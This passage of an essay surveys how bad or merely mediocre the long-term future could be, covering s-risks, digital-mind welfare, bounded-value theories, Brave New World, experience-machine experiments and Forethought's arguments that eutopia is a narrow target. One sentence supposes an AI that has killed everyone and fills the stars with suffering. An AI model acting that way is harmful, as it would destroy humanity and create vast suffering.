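The focus on the worst futures follows from how much more suffering they could contain. The mostly happy galaxy contains 10¹² units of suffering in its worst lives, while the galaxy where everyone lives at −1,000 contains a million times as much. Even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the worse galaxy contributes 1,000 times as much expected suffering as the mostly happy galaxy would if it were certain. At 1 in a million, the two contribute about the same.

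Nobody knows how likely this is. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence of suffering on this scale, and most people and AI systems would have reasons to use their resources for something else. Wealth and medicine have reduced many human ills, and a future civilisation might remove the rest without our help.

The case for concern is that disaster could come about in many ways, and only one of them has to happen. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. But this calculation assumes the 1% figure, which sceptics dispute. Slavery and factory farming show that indifference can cause enormous suffering, but we can't infer from them whether a much more capable civilisation would still find suffering useful.

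There is also a practical doubt about whether anyone can predict what would reduce s-risks centuries from now. DiGiovanni suggests either finding and preventing events that could soon lock in conditions for suffering, which requires predicting less far ahead, or leaving later generations in a better position to act.

### Minds that run as software

Many of these scenarios involve software that can suffer, but it is controversial whether any software can. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a suitable program could be conscious on any hardware. Other theories require something biological. Even if software could feel, a program might talk about pain without being in pain, or be in pain while silently managing a factory.

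Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. The respondents disagreed about whether such minds would mostly fare well or badly. Many of them worked on digital minds, and people who choose this field may be more likely to think such minds are possible. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

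Even a small probability that software is conscious could matter a great deal, because software is so easy to copy. Suppose that the happy galaxy also runs 10¹⁸ programs, each of which would have a life worth −1 if it were conscious. If there is a 10% chance that they are all conscious, the expected loss is 10¹⁷, twice the total value of the happy people's lives. If the programs would enjoy their work instead, the same chance would triple the galaxy's expected value. Whether they would suffer or enjoy their work depends on how their designers build them. DiGiovanni considers it unclear how hard it would be to design useful minds that suffer little or not at all. Most builders may do so anyway if it is easy, but if it is expensive, someone will have to be willing to pay for it.

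If people deny that a conscious program can feel, they could leave it to suffer with no way to prove that it does. The opposite mistake, treating an unconscious program as a person, could waste resources or let machines that feel nothing displace people. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes the treatment and legal rights of digital beings among the decisions that could become locked in after AGI. If that is right, a civilisation might have to set these rules before it knows which of its machines can suffer.

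### Infernotopia

Some theories put a ceiling on how good the future can be. On these theories, once a hundred billion people live wonderful lives in a free and safe society, adding more of them improves the outcome very little. A civilisation could then get near the best outcome without doing anything extraordinary, but Forethought argues that such a ceiling could also make human survival bad in expectation.

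The first question is whether badness has a limit too. In an "infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this future happen or use a risky technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the infernotopia ten times as large. Ten times as many victims seems many times worse. If it were hardly any worse, even a modest chance of the painless end would justify the gamble. If it is exactly ten times as bad, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. Forethought's text gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently by a slip.

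Now let the best possible future be worth +1 and an infernotopia around one star be worth −1. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If badness grows in proportion to size, the worst future, in which all of them are devoted to suffering, is worth −10²². Suppose this future has probability *p* and the best possible future happens otherwise. The expected value of survival is then (1 − *p*) − 10²²*p*, which is negative if *p* is above about 1 in 10²², roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row.

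No one could be confident that the probability is so low. Forethought presents the result as a problem for theories with a ceiling on value, rather than as a case for extinction. Someone who wants to keep the ceiling could question several premises.

One is that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. If the worst future were only 1,000 times as bad as the best is good, survival would be worthwhile as long as the probability *p* of the worst future was below about 1 in 1,000. But if badness had a limit, a hell already close to that limit would hardly get worse as it grew, which Forethought finds very implausible.

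A less obvious premise is that badness grows in proportion to size. Badness could instead grow without limit, but more slowly than size. The table shows how much this matters for *N* star systems full of suffering.

| How badness grows | Value of the worst future | Survival is bad in expectation if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *N* | −10²² | 1 in 10²² |
| With the square root of *N* | −10¹¹ | 1 in 100 billion |
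| Doubles when *N* grows tenfold | About −4 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Rises by 1 when *N* grows tenfold | −23 | 1 in 24 |

None of these rules has a floor, so the lack of a floor is not enough to produce the figure of 10²². However, the slower rules imply that the last billion victims matter less than the first billion, which is hard to justify to the last billion.

The argument also assumes that our part of the universe is all that exists. If the ceiling applies to total well-being in the universe, and there are vast numbers of beings elsewhere, we can change that total only slightly. Over that small range, a curve with a ceiling is almost a straight line, so good and bad futures of the same size would count about equally. This removes most of the asymmetry, but it makes the value of our future depend on beings elsewhere that we may never encounter.

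Another option is to ignore extremely small probabilities. Some philosophers adopt a ceiling because they don't want a tiny chance of an enormous good to dominate every decision, and they could also refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous evil dominate. This works only if the chance is tiny, so someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a universe full of torment can't ignore it on these grounds.

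The simplest response is to give up the ceiling on how good a future can be. On the total view, a good future that fills 10²² star systems is also 10²² times as good as one that fills a single system. If the best future is as good as the worst is bad, survival has positive expected value as long as the best is more likely and the futures in between are good on balance.

A ceiling can change our assessment of the mostly happy galaxy, depending on where we apply it. Suppose the ceiling equals the value of a hundred billion lives at +50, or 5 × 10¹². If it applies to the overall total, the galaxy is near the ceiling and therefore nearly perfect. If it applies only to happiness, and we subtract the suffering afterwards, the galaxy is worth 5 × 10¹² − 10¹² = 4 × 10¹². Five such galaxies would then have a total value of zero, because their suffering would reach 5 × 10¹² while their happiness would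 still be capped at 5 × 10¹². A sixth would make the future worse than an empty one, even though only one person in a million suffers in each galaxy.

Even if all the premises are true, they do not show that anyone should try to end humanity. Most moral theories prohibit mass killing, whatever its expected value. Human extinction might not prevent the worst future either, since an AI that had killed everyone could still settle the same stars and fill them with suffering.

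## Brave New World: people designed to be content

A future can seem bad even if almost nobody in it suffers. The World State in *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) has ended war, poverty, sickness and most unhappiness, and nearly everyone in it would say that they live well. Yet most readers consider it a dystopia.

### How the World State stays stable

The state grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who manage things, to Epsilons, who do the simplest work. For the lower castes, technicians make a fertilised egg divide into as many as 96 identical embryos, enough to staff a small factory. They also deprive these embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains and bodies. Embryos destined for the tropics get uncomfortable doses of X-rays whenever they are cold, so that they will always hate the cold. The director of the hatchery says the secret of happiness and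 virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

Adults have no parents or spouses. They work seven and a half hours a day, then enjoy games, casual sex, films that stimulate the sense of touch, and a drug called soma that removes distress. When a group of low-caste workers riots, the police spray soma vapour and play a recorded speech, and within two minutes the rioters are kissing each other. The state bans Shakespeare and the Bible. It sends dissidents, whom another world dictatorship might torture, to islands where they live among other people who don't fit in.

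### Mond's defence

Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, defends this system to John, a young man who grew up outside it. His speeches amount to an argument with five premises:

1. People are happy when they get what they want and never want what they can't get.
2. Only a stable society can keep them happy in this way.
3. Society needs most people to do dull work, which will make them miserable and rebellious unless somebody has designed them to like it.
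4. Great art, free science and religion threaten stability.
5. Happiness matters more than art, truth and God.

Mond concludes that rulers should design most people to like dull work, and should suppress art, science and religion. To support the third premise, he cites an experiment in which the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the low-grade jobs, and within six years the Alphas were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 people. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

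Huxley invented this experiment, so it is evidence only of what he found plausible. Even within the story, it tested only people whose upbringing had prepared them for Alpha work. Mond admits the state has thousands of plans for labour-saving devices that it refuses to use. He says the Controllers once gave everyone in Ireland a four-hour day, and the only results were unrest and more soma. But the Irish workers had been conditioned for long hours and had little else to do. If machines can do the dull work, the third premise fails, and the castes serve only to keep society from changing.

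The fourth premise is also weak. Mond argues that nobody can write tragedies without social instability, but people in a stable society could still read old ones. When John rejects comfort and demands poetry, danger and freedom, Mond replies that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", including the right to have cancer and too little to eat. John claims all of these rights, but neither man considers a society that cures cancer and also lets people read *Othello*.

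### Is this a good life?

The fifth premise depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter, so they should rate the World State highly. They could still object that its pleasures are shallow, and that love or great music would feel better. Comparing these pleasures is hard because, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out, hedonists risk grouping very different experiences under the word "pleasure". The paper also describes the philosopher Fred Feldman's case of Stoicus, a man who wants only peace and quiet and gets it, with no sensory pleasure or pain. His life seems to go well, which suggests that getting what one wants also matters.

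On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. A society can satisfy people's desires by changing the world to fit them or by changing the desires to fit what people already have. A simple desire theory gives no reason to prefer changing the world, so it implies that people's lives go well in the World State too.

Some desire theorists count only informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. But an Epsilon cannot understand those facts. A version of him that understood them would be so different that its preferences might be a poor guide to what is good for him.

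Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) gives friendship as an example, and other lists include knowledge, love and achievement. Epsilons have almost none of these. Most lists also include pleasure, however, so an Epsilon's life could still be worth living. The World State might then be a disappointing future rather than one in which life goes badly, though it could count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

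### Desires that fit the circumstances

The political theorist Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable of the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He feels better, although he still has no grapes. The economist Amartya Sen gives a real example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but under 3% of widows did. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were healthier.

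One reason to give such satisfaction less weight is that it is poor evidence of how well someone is doing, since the widows would probably have said much the same if their health had been worse. Another is that the desires are not really the person's own if they formed under pressure or if others created them to serve themselves.

Adaptation can also be good for people. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess is surely better off than one who spends her life wishing she could climb. We also can't dismiss a desire just because it comes from upbringing, since upbringing partly shapes everyone's desires. Mond makes this point when he says that we all go through life inside a bottle, and that Alphas merely have larger bottles.

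One way to test whether a preference is only an adaptation is to offer people more options and see whether it changes. If the fox eats the grapes as soon as someone lowers the branch, his dislike was only an adaptation. But the test works only when the adaptation is mild. An Epsilon offered a university place would still turn it down, because the technicians have removed his capacity to enjoy it.

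An Epsilon does have another complaint. He began as an embryo that could have developed normally, and technicians damaged it. A being designed from the start to enjoy simple work can't make this complaint. It could not have had a richer life, because a being with richer desires would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If creating such a being is wrong, the reason may be that the designers could have created someone with a better life instead.

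### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment to test whether anything matters to us besides how life feels. He imagined a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while you float in a tank. Once inside, you forget that you plugged in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

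Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, many philosophers took this as a decisive argument against hedonism. The best version of the argument is that people refuse because contact with reality is valuable in itself. It depends on this being the right explanation, and since 2010 several experiments have looked for others.

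Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 students Nozick's original question, and 84% chose reality. But about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, nearly everyone should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard suggests that people prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias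 when it is irrational. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so each of his percentages could easily be off by 15 to 20 points. His version also has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid this by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences were in the machine, and he must now choose between the machine and reality for good. About 55% of students thought the machine would be better for him.

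Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think that the large gain in happiness outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this experiment because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better criticism is that Boris gives up no happiness by living in reality, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

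People may also refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their friends and families. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults online whether plugging in would be best for themselves, and 58% said no. This fell to 32% when he added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Situation | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
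| Nozick's original question | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine; real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine; really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine; really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |
| Online version of the original question | 140 | 58% |
| The same, but family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 32% |

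*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) considers whether apparent status quo bias is really a sensible wish to keep one's relationships. The experiments can't yet distinguish the two. They do suggest that most people value reality but will trade it for enough happiness, especially if they don't have to give up the people they love. This seriously weakens the experience machine as a simple refutation of hedonism, but it doesn't show that hedonism is true, because a majority can be wrong about what is good for them.

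Citizens of the World State have real jobs and meet real people, so it is also not an experience machine. Soma in small doses is more like a pill that improves one's mood. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people such a pill instead of the machine, the share who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. An opponent of the World State therefore can't rely only on the value of reality. Knowledge and love are more relevant, but the experiments help less here because the participants already had relationships to lose, and Epsilons have never had any.

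### When everyone approves

In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill thinks that after AGI, a dictator would more likely have sincere supporters than the secretly hateful subjects people usually imagine in a dystopia, because he could design them to support him. Most new beings would probably be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A ruler who was certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone, but the World State still needs riot police and censors because its conditioning is imperfect.

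This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. In that case, a free society could stop improving morally if all parents gave their children the moral views of the day. Adults might also change themselves. A believer could make himself unable to doubt his faith, or make himself want to obey a religious teacher and want never to lose that desire.

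If people were designed to approve of their society, the usual signs that something is wrong, such as protests, full prisons and people trying to leave, would disappear. Elections would not help either, because these people would keep re-electing the regime. Opinion polls would also stop being useful evidence. Suppose we think a society is equally likely to be good or bad, and the probability that a poll finds most people content is 80% in a good society and 30% in a bad one. A favourable result then raises our confidence that the society is good from 50% to about 73%. If the probability is 99% in both cases because people were designed to be content, the same result leaves our confidence at 50%.

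Records of how the designers chose people's preferences would be better evidence. If the designers could just as easily have made people love the opposite regime, and picked whichever preferences suited themselves, the people's approval should carry no weight. An observer could also examine bodies and minds directly. Measuring the oxygen in the bottles, for example, would show that the state damages Epsilon embryos. Detecting suffering in software minds would require methods that do not rely on self-reports.

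A society could also keep creating some people without designing them to approve of it, and see what they think. John's reaction is weak evidence of this kind, because he is one man and his upbringing taught him to admire suffering. A thousand children with varied upbringings would be a much better test, provided the society let them read anything, leave, and argue for changes.

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we compare two pleasures by asking people who know both. Mond is one of the few who qualify, since he was a good physicist and has read Shakespeare. He chose to become a Controller, but admits to John that he sometimes regrets giving up science. The choice also gave him enormous power, so he is not an impartial judge.

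All these methods would reveal manipulation more easily than a bad life. A hedonist could accept every fact about how the Epsilons came to be content and still think that they live well. Somebody would also have to want to use the methods, and a society that had already designed everyone to approve of it might contain nobody who saw a reason to check. It would therefore be best to set up such tests before people gained the power to design each other.

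### Boredom after every problem is solved

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that even a free and perfected world would leave people with nothing to live for. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has stayed 42 for three centuries by taking an elixir. She has become bored and cold, and she stops taking the elixir and dies.

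Williams thinks this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. "Categorical desires", such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened. If it changes enough to make new things matter, the person who enjoys them will have little connection to the one who wanted to live for ever.

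People would take a very long time to run out of things to do. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books, which would take 2.5 million years to read at one a week. In reply to Williams, the philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that we can return to many pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, indefinitely if we leave enough time in between. People also change gradually during an ordinary life without feeling that their later years belong to someone else. Williams's argument is more persuasive about living for ever than about living for a few thousand years.

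Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a problem that could arise much sooner. In a "solved world", superintelligent AI does everything better than people can, so human effort has no practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book explains that most earlier utopias were shallow by comparison, because they still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better. In Bostrom's world, even self-improvement might be pointless. Someone who goes to the gym to get fit, or studies to learn French, could get the same result from a machine without the effort.

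Bostrom suggests several things that could still make life worth living. The simplest is pleasure, which technology could make far greater than anything we feel now. People could also have richer experiences, such as a deep appreciation of beauty. They could do things for their own sake, as children do when they play. They could give themselves artificial purposes, such as reaching a summit on foot, which a helicopter couldn't help them do. And they could keep purposes that come from relationships and traditions. For example, if your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine can't do it for you, however well it sings.

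Bostrom doesn't think a future must be exciting to be good, since interesting times are often terrible to live through. Mond similarly says that happiness is never as grand as misfortune, but he uses the point to justify banning tragedies. Bostrom uses it to warn us against judging a future by how good a story it would make.

Reviewers have complained that Bostrom doesn't settle the question he raises. Robin Hanson's *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes one who calls Bostrom's book a survey of all possible answers rather than an attempt at the harder task of making specific predictions. Another objection is that work gives life much of its meaning, so games and hobbies could not replace it. This may be true of people who grew up expecting to work, but many retired people live happily without it. Most of them, though, once did work that others needed, and nobody in a solved world would have that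 to look back on.

People in a solved world could also change their own natures, and might remove their capacity for boredom. Williams warns that a person may be free of boredom only because they haven't noticed or reflected enough. One person might use the change to go on studying music for 10,000 years, and another to watch the same film every night. A hedonist would rate the two lives equally if they felt equally good. On an objective list theory, the musician would be much better off, although the other person would never find out what was missing.

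## Common-sense utopia and how much value it may miss

The World State makes people content by giving up freedom, love and truth. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future that keeps all three, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures to live in. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

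Most people would be delighted with a common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still miss most of the value that civilisation might have achieved.

The argument uses gambles to measure value. Extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. If a guaranteed future is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, its value is *p*. A future is "mostly great" above 0.5 and a eutopia above 0.9. If common-sense utopia is worth only 0.05, then a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This comparison ranks outcomes and does not imply that anyone may gamble with other people's lives. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the argument, says that its authors'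 own intuitions strongly favour the safe option, but that they think those intuitions are wrong.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

The argument begins with the present, which is, according to many moral views, a catastrophe that most people overlook. For an opponent of abortion, the world permits over 70 million killings a year. For someone who cares equally about people in every country, rich societies let millions of children die of preventable diseases. Most religions imply that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. These views can't all be right, but on each of them, humanity has wasted much of what modern wealth made possible, and most of those responsible feel they are doing nothing wrong.

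Some of these failings might disappear as the world gets richer. For example, cheap meat substitutes might end factory farming. So Moorhouse and MacAskill look for mistakes that could persist even if everyone were rich and free.

Population size is one choice that could lead a common-sense utopia to miss much of the available value. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with lives worth +50 or 10 trillion people with lives worth +5. On the total view, the larger population is ten times as good. A critical-level view values each life by how far it is above or below some positive level. If that level is +6, the smaller population is worth 4.4 trillion and the larger one is worth −10 trillion, which is worse than having no people. A society that chose the wrong theory could therefore lose most of the available value, or create a future worse than an empty one, while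 all its members were glad to be alive.

Digital minds present a similar problem. If people own them as they own software today, the minds' lives might be much worse than they could have been. If digital minds get full voting rights, they might soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. A civilisation could also be wrong about well-being. It might fill its planets with simple minds in constant bliss, which an objective list theorist would consider nearly worthless. Or it might fill them with people who learn, strive and love, when a hedonist would think the same resources could have produced far more pleasure.

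Almost any rule for using space could go wrong. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, while others would see each lifeless planet as a wasted opportunity. Even at a discount rate of 2% a year, a happy life 1,000 years from now counts for less than two-billionths as much as one today, so a society that wrongly discounted the future could use up resources that later generations would have used much better.

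### A rich world where wild animals suffer

A civilisation could also avoid any dramatic mistake but stop improving. Suppose the population levels off at about 10 billion, poverty disappears, people become somewhat happier, and nobody ever settles another planet. This would be a disappointing future if much better ones were possible.

A common-sense utopia could even be bad overall if wild animals count. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young soon starve or get eaten. Suppose, on the same kind of scale as for farmed animals, that each of the 10 billion people scores +8, while 10 trillion wild animals have a moral weight of 0.01 and an average score of −1. The people contribute +80 billion and the animals −100 billion, so the total is −20 billion. With a moral weight of 0.005, the total would be +30 billion. Nobody knows the right weights, or even whether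 the average wild animal's life is bad.

Wild animals, like farmed ones, have nothing to trade for better treatment. Many people also value untouched nature and would oppose any attempt to end predation. A small group of altruists might still reduce disease and hunger among wild animals if future technology made this cheap, but only if those who value untouched nature allowed it.

Common-sense utopia avoids the problem by definition, since its animals suffer very little. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe its Earth as "untrammelled", which is hard to combine with so little suffering. Parasites and starvation will remain unless people manage almost every forest and ocean.

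### Value as a product

How much one mistake costs depends on how the parts of a good future combine. If they add up, a future that scores 0.7 on each of five equally important factors achieves 70% of the best possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the factors may multiply instead. Suppose that they are happiness, freedom, diversity, population and the treatment of digital minds, and that each is independent of the others. The value is then

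0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

To reach a value of 0.5, the future would need to score about 0.87 on every factor, and to reach 0.9 it would need about 0.98. One very low score could eliminate most of the value. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* includes a model in which a future's value is the product of five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. If we treat the 99.9th-percentile future as the best feasible one, only about 1.5% of futures are even half as good.

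Independence makes a large difference. If each future had the same score on all five factors, for example because they all depended on wise institutions, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17. This is more than five times as high as with independent factors, although the average score on each factor is still 0.5.

It is debatable whether value works like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one flaw to a person who has good friends, money and physical health but suffers from severe depression. That person's well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. The comparison makes it plausible that some good things are worth little without others. But if value were strictly the product of different goods, a civilisation of happy, free people with almost no diversity would be almost worthless, whereas many people would think it merely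 lacked something good.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the factors. Splitting freedom into political and personal freedom, each at 0.7, would lower the value from 17% to 12% without changing anything in the world. And if there are many factors, perfecting one adds little value. With ten factors at 0.5, it raises the value of the future only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Linear and bounded value

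A more general argument concerns how the value of a civilisation's future grows with the resources it uses well. On a linear view, such as the total view, value grows in proportion to resources, because a second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first. On a bounded view, value rises steeply at first and then levels off below a ceiling. Common-sense utopia needs only one star system, so it would achieve almost none of the possible value on a linear view, but it could already be near the ceiling on a bounded one.

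Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. The table compares four views, on the assumption that common-sense utopia achieves 80% of any upper limit on the value our civilisation can contribute and contains negligible suffering.

| View | Share of the best value that common-sense utopia achieves | Near-best futures |
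|---|---|---|
| Linear | At most about 1 part in 10²² | Narrow target |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Usually almost as little, if many others live elsewhere | Narrow target |
| Ceiling on our civilisation's goods, with its bads counted separately | 80% | Narrow target, because a tiny share of bads can spoil them |
| Ceiling on our civilisation's goods minus its bads | 80% | Broad target |

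On a linear view, a civilisation can achieve most of the possible value only if it uses most of the resources it can reach, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 20 billion galaxies. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. The civilisation also has to use those galaxies very well, because some minds may produce far more value than others from the same energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. But if the best possible minds felt ten times as much joy as human-like minds for the same energy, a universe full of happy people would achieve only a tenth of the possible value.

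A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may not bring common-sense utopia close to the best we could achieve, because many happy systems may already exist elsewhere. Suppose that *n* star systems like common-sense utopia are together worth *n*/(*n* + 0.25). If nobody lives anywhere else, one such system is worth 0.8, and the ceiling is 1. If a trillion happy systems already exist elsewhere, the universe is very close to its ceiling. As with the infernotopia, the curve is then almost straight, so adding one more system adds only about a thousandth as much value as adding a thousand.

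This is also an objection to the view, because whether we should be satisfied with one happy solar system would depend on how many aliens live in places we can never reach.

Some curves avoid this problem. If *n* systems are worth 1 − 5⁻ⁿ, adding one always adds 80% of the value that adding an unlimited number would, however many exist elsewhere. But if we apply this formula to suffering by making *n* negative, ten systems of suffering are almost 10 million times as bad as the best future is good.

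The ceiling could apply only to the difference our own civilisation makes. Distant aliens would then no longer matter, but Forethought points out that such views can rule out an action that plainly improves the odds. Suppose a distant region is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and our action would add 11 if it is worth 0 and subtract 9 if it is worth 10. The region would then be equally likely to be worth 11 or 1, which is an improvement because each possible value is higher by 1. But if gains above 5 count only as 5, the action is treated as an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 9, so the view rules it out.

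The remaining choice is how to combine good and bad. One version caps the value of goods and the disvalue of bads at the same size, then adds the two. Such a view needs little good to approach its upper limit, but it is extremely sensitive to suffering. If a single star system is enough to get more than halfway to either limit, a civilisation that fills 10²² systems and devotes just one to suffering achieves less than half the possible value. One system in 10²² is the same proportion as about four millionths of a cent in $400 trillion.

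The other version subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. This is the one clearly easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, but it lets a tiny change greatly alter a future's value. If millions of happy galaxies exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of suffering, the future is worth nothing, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. If badness has no floor, the view may also favour extinction, as in the infernotopia case.

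### Would reflective people agree?

A narrow target need not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people with plenty of time and excellent AI advisers would come to agree on what is best and act on it.

People already agree about a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and someone who values achievement can both support a cure for malaria and still disagree completely about how to use a galaxy. People may also agree because they have reflected so little. Like two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions, they could end up far apart if they reflected for much longer.

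Social pressure explains some agreement too. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress does not give much assurance either, since people judge it by the values it produced.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and careful reasoners, even aliens and AI systems, might all discover them. But the truth could be strange or very demanding. If believing it automatically made people want to act on it, some might choose not to find out. If believing it did not motivate them, people could accept the truth and carry on as before, as many people do when they believe they should give more to charity.

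If there are no moral facts, the best future by a person's own standards could be the one they would want after ideal reflection. People start with different values and would reflect in different ways, so there is little reason to expect them all to want the same future. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which minds to create. On a linear view, each might regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless.

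This pessimism depends partly on the earlier argument that near-best futures are a narrow target. If reflection led most people to an easygoing view, they could disagree about many details and still get most of what they valued.

Wealth might also make people more altruistic, because they would eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. Present evidence is not very encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Future fortunes could be much larger, but their owners might spend them on monuments or on millions of happy copies of themselves.

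### Trade between moral views

People may not need to agree if they can trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority holds the total view. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority settled all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also create things that satisfy two views at once, as when hedonists and people who value wisdom agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought expects AI to make such bargains easier by finding possible deals and enforcing contracts.

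Trade works much less well between linear views that want different things from every galaxy. If two groups each want to fill the universe with worshippers of their own god, neither has much to offer the other, even though their values look similar. Either could bargain more easily with an environmentalist. If the correct moral view is linear and its supporters control 1% of the galaxies, they may therefore achieve little more than 1% of what is possible. They will achieve even less if a majority bans the things they value most.

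Threats could make these bargains harmful. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to torture billions of them unless he gives her his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by Bob's standards than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be at a disadvantage, because they would be less willing to make threats.

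Even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. If people used 2% of all resources to carry out threats, and the resulting suffering counted 50 times as much as the happiness those resources could have produced, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. Laws might prevent this, but Forethought is not sure that all groups would accept such laws or that the laws would last. Little public research exists on the subject, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

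In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it might be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

### Is common-sense utopia good enough?

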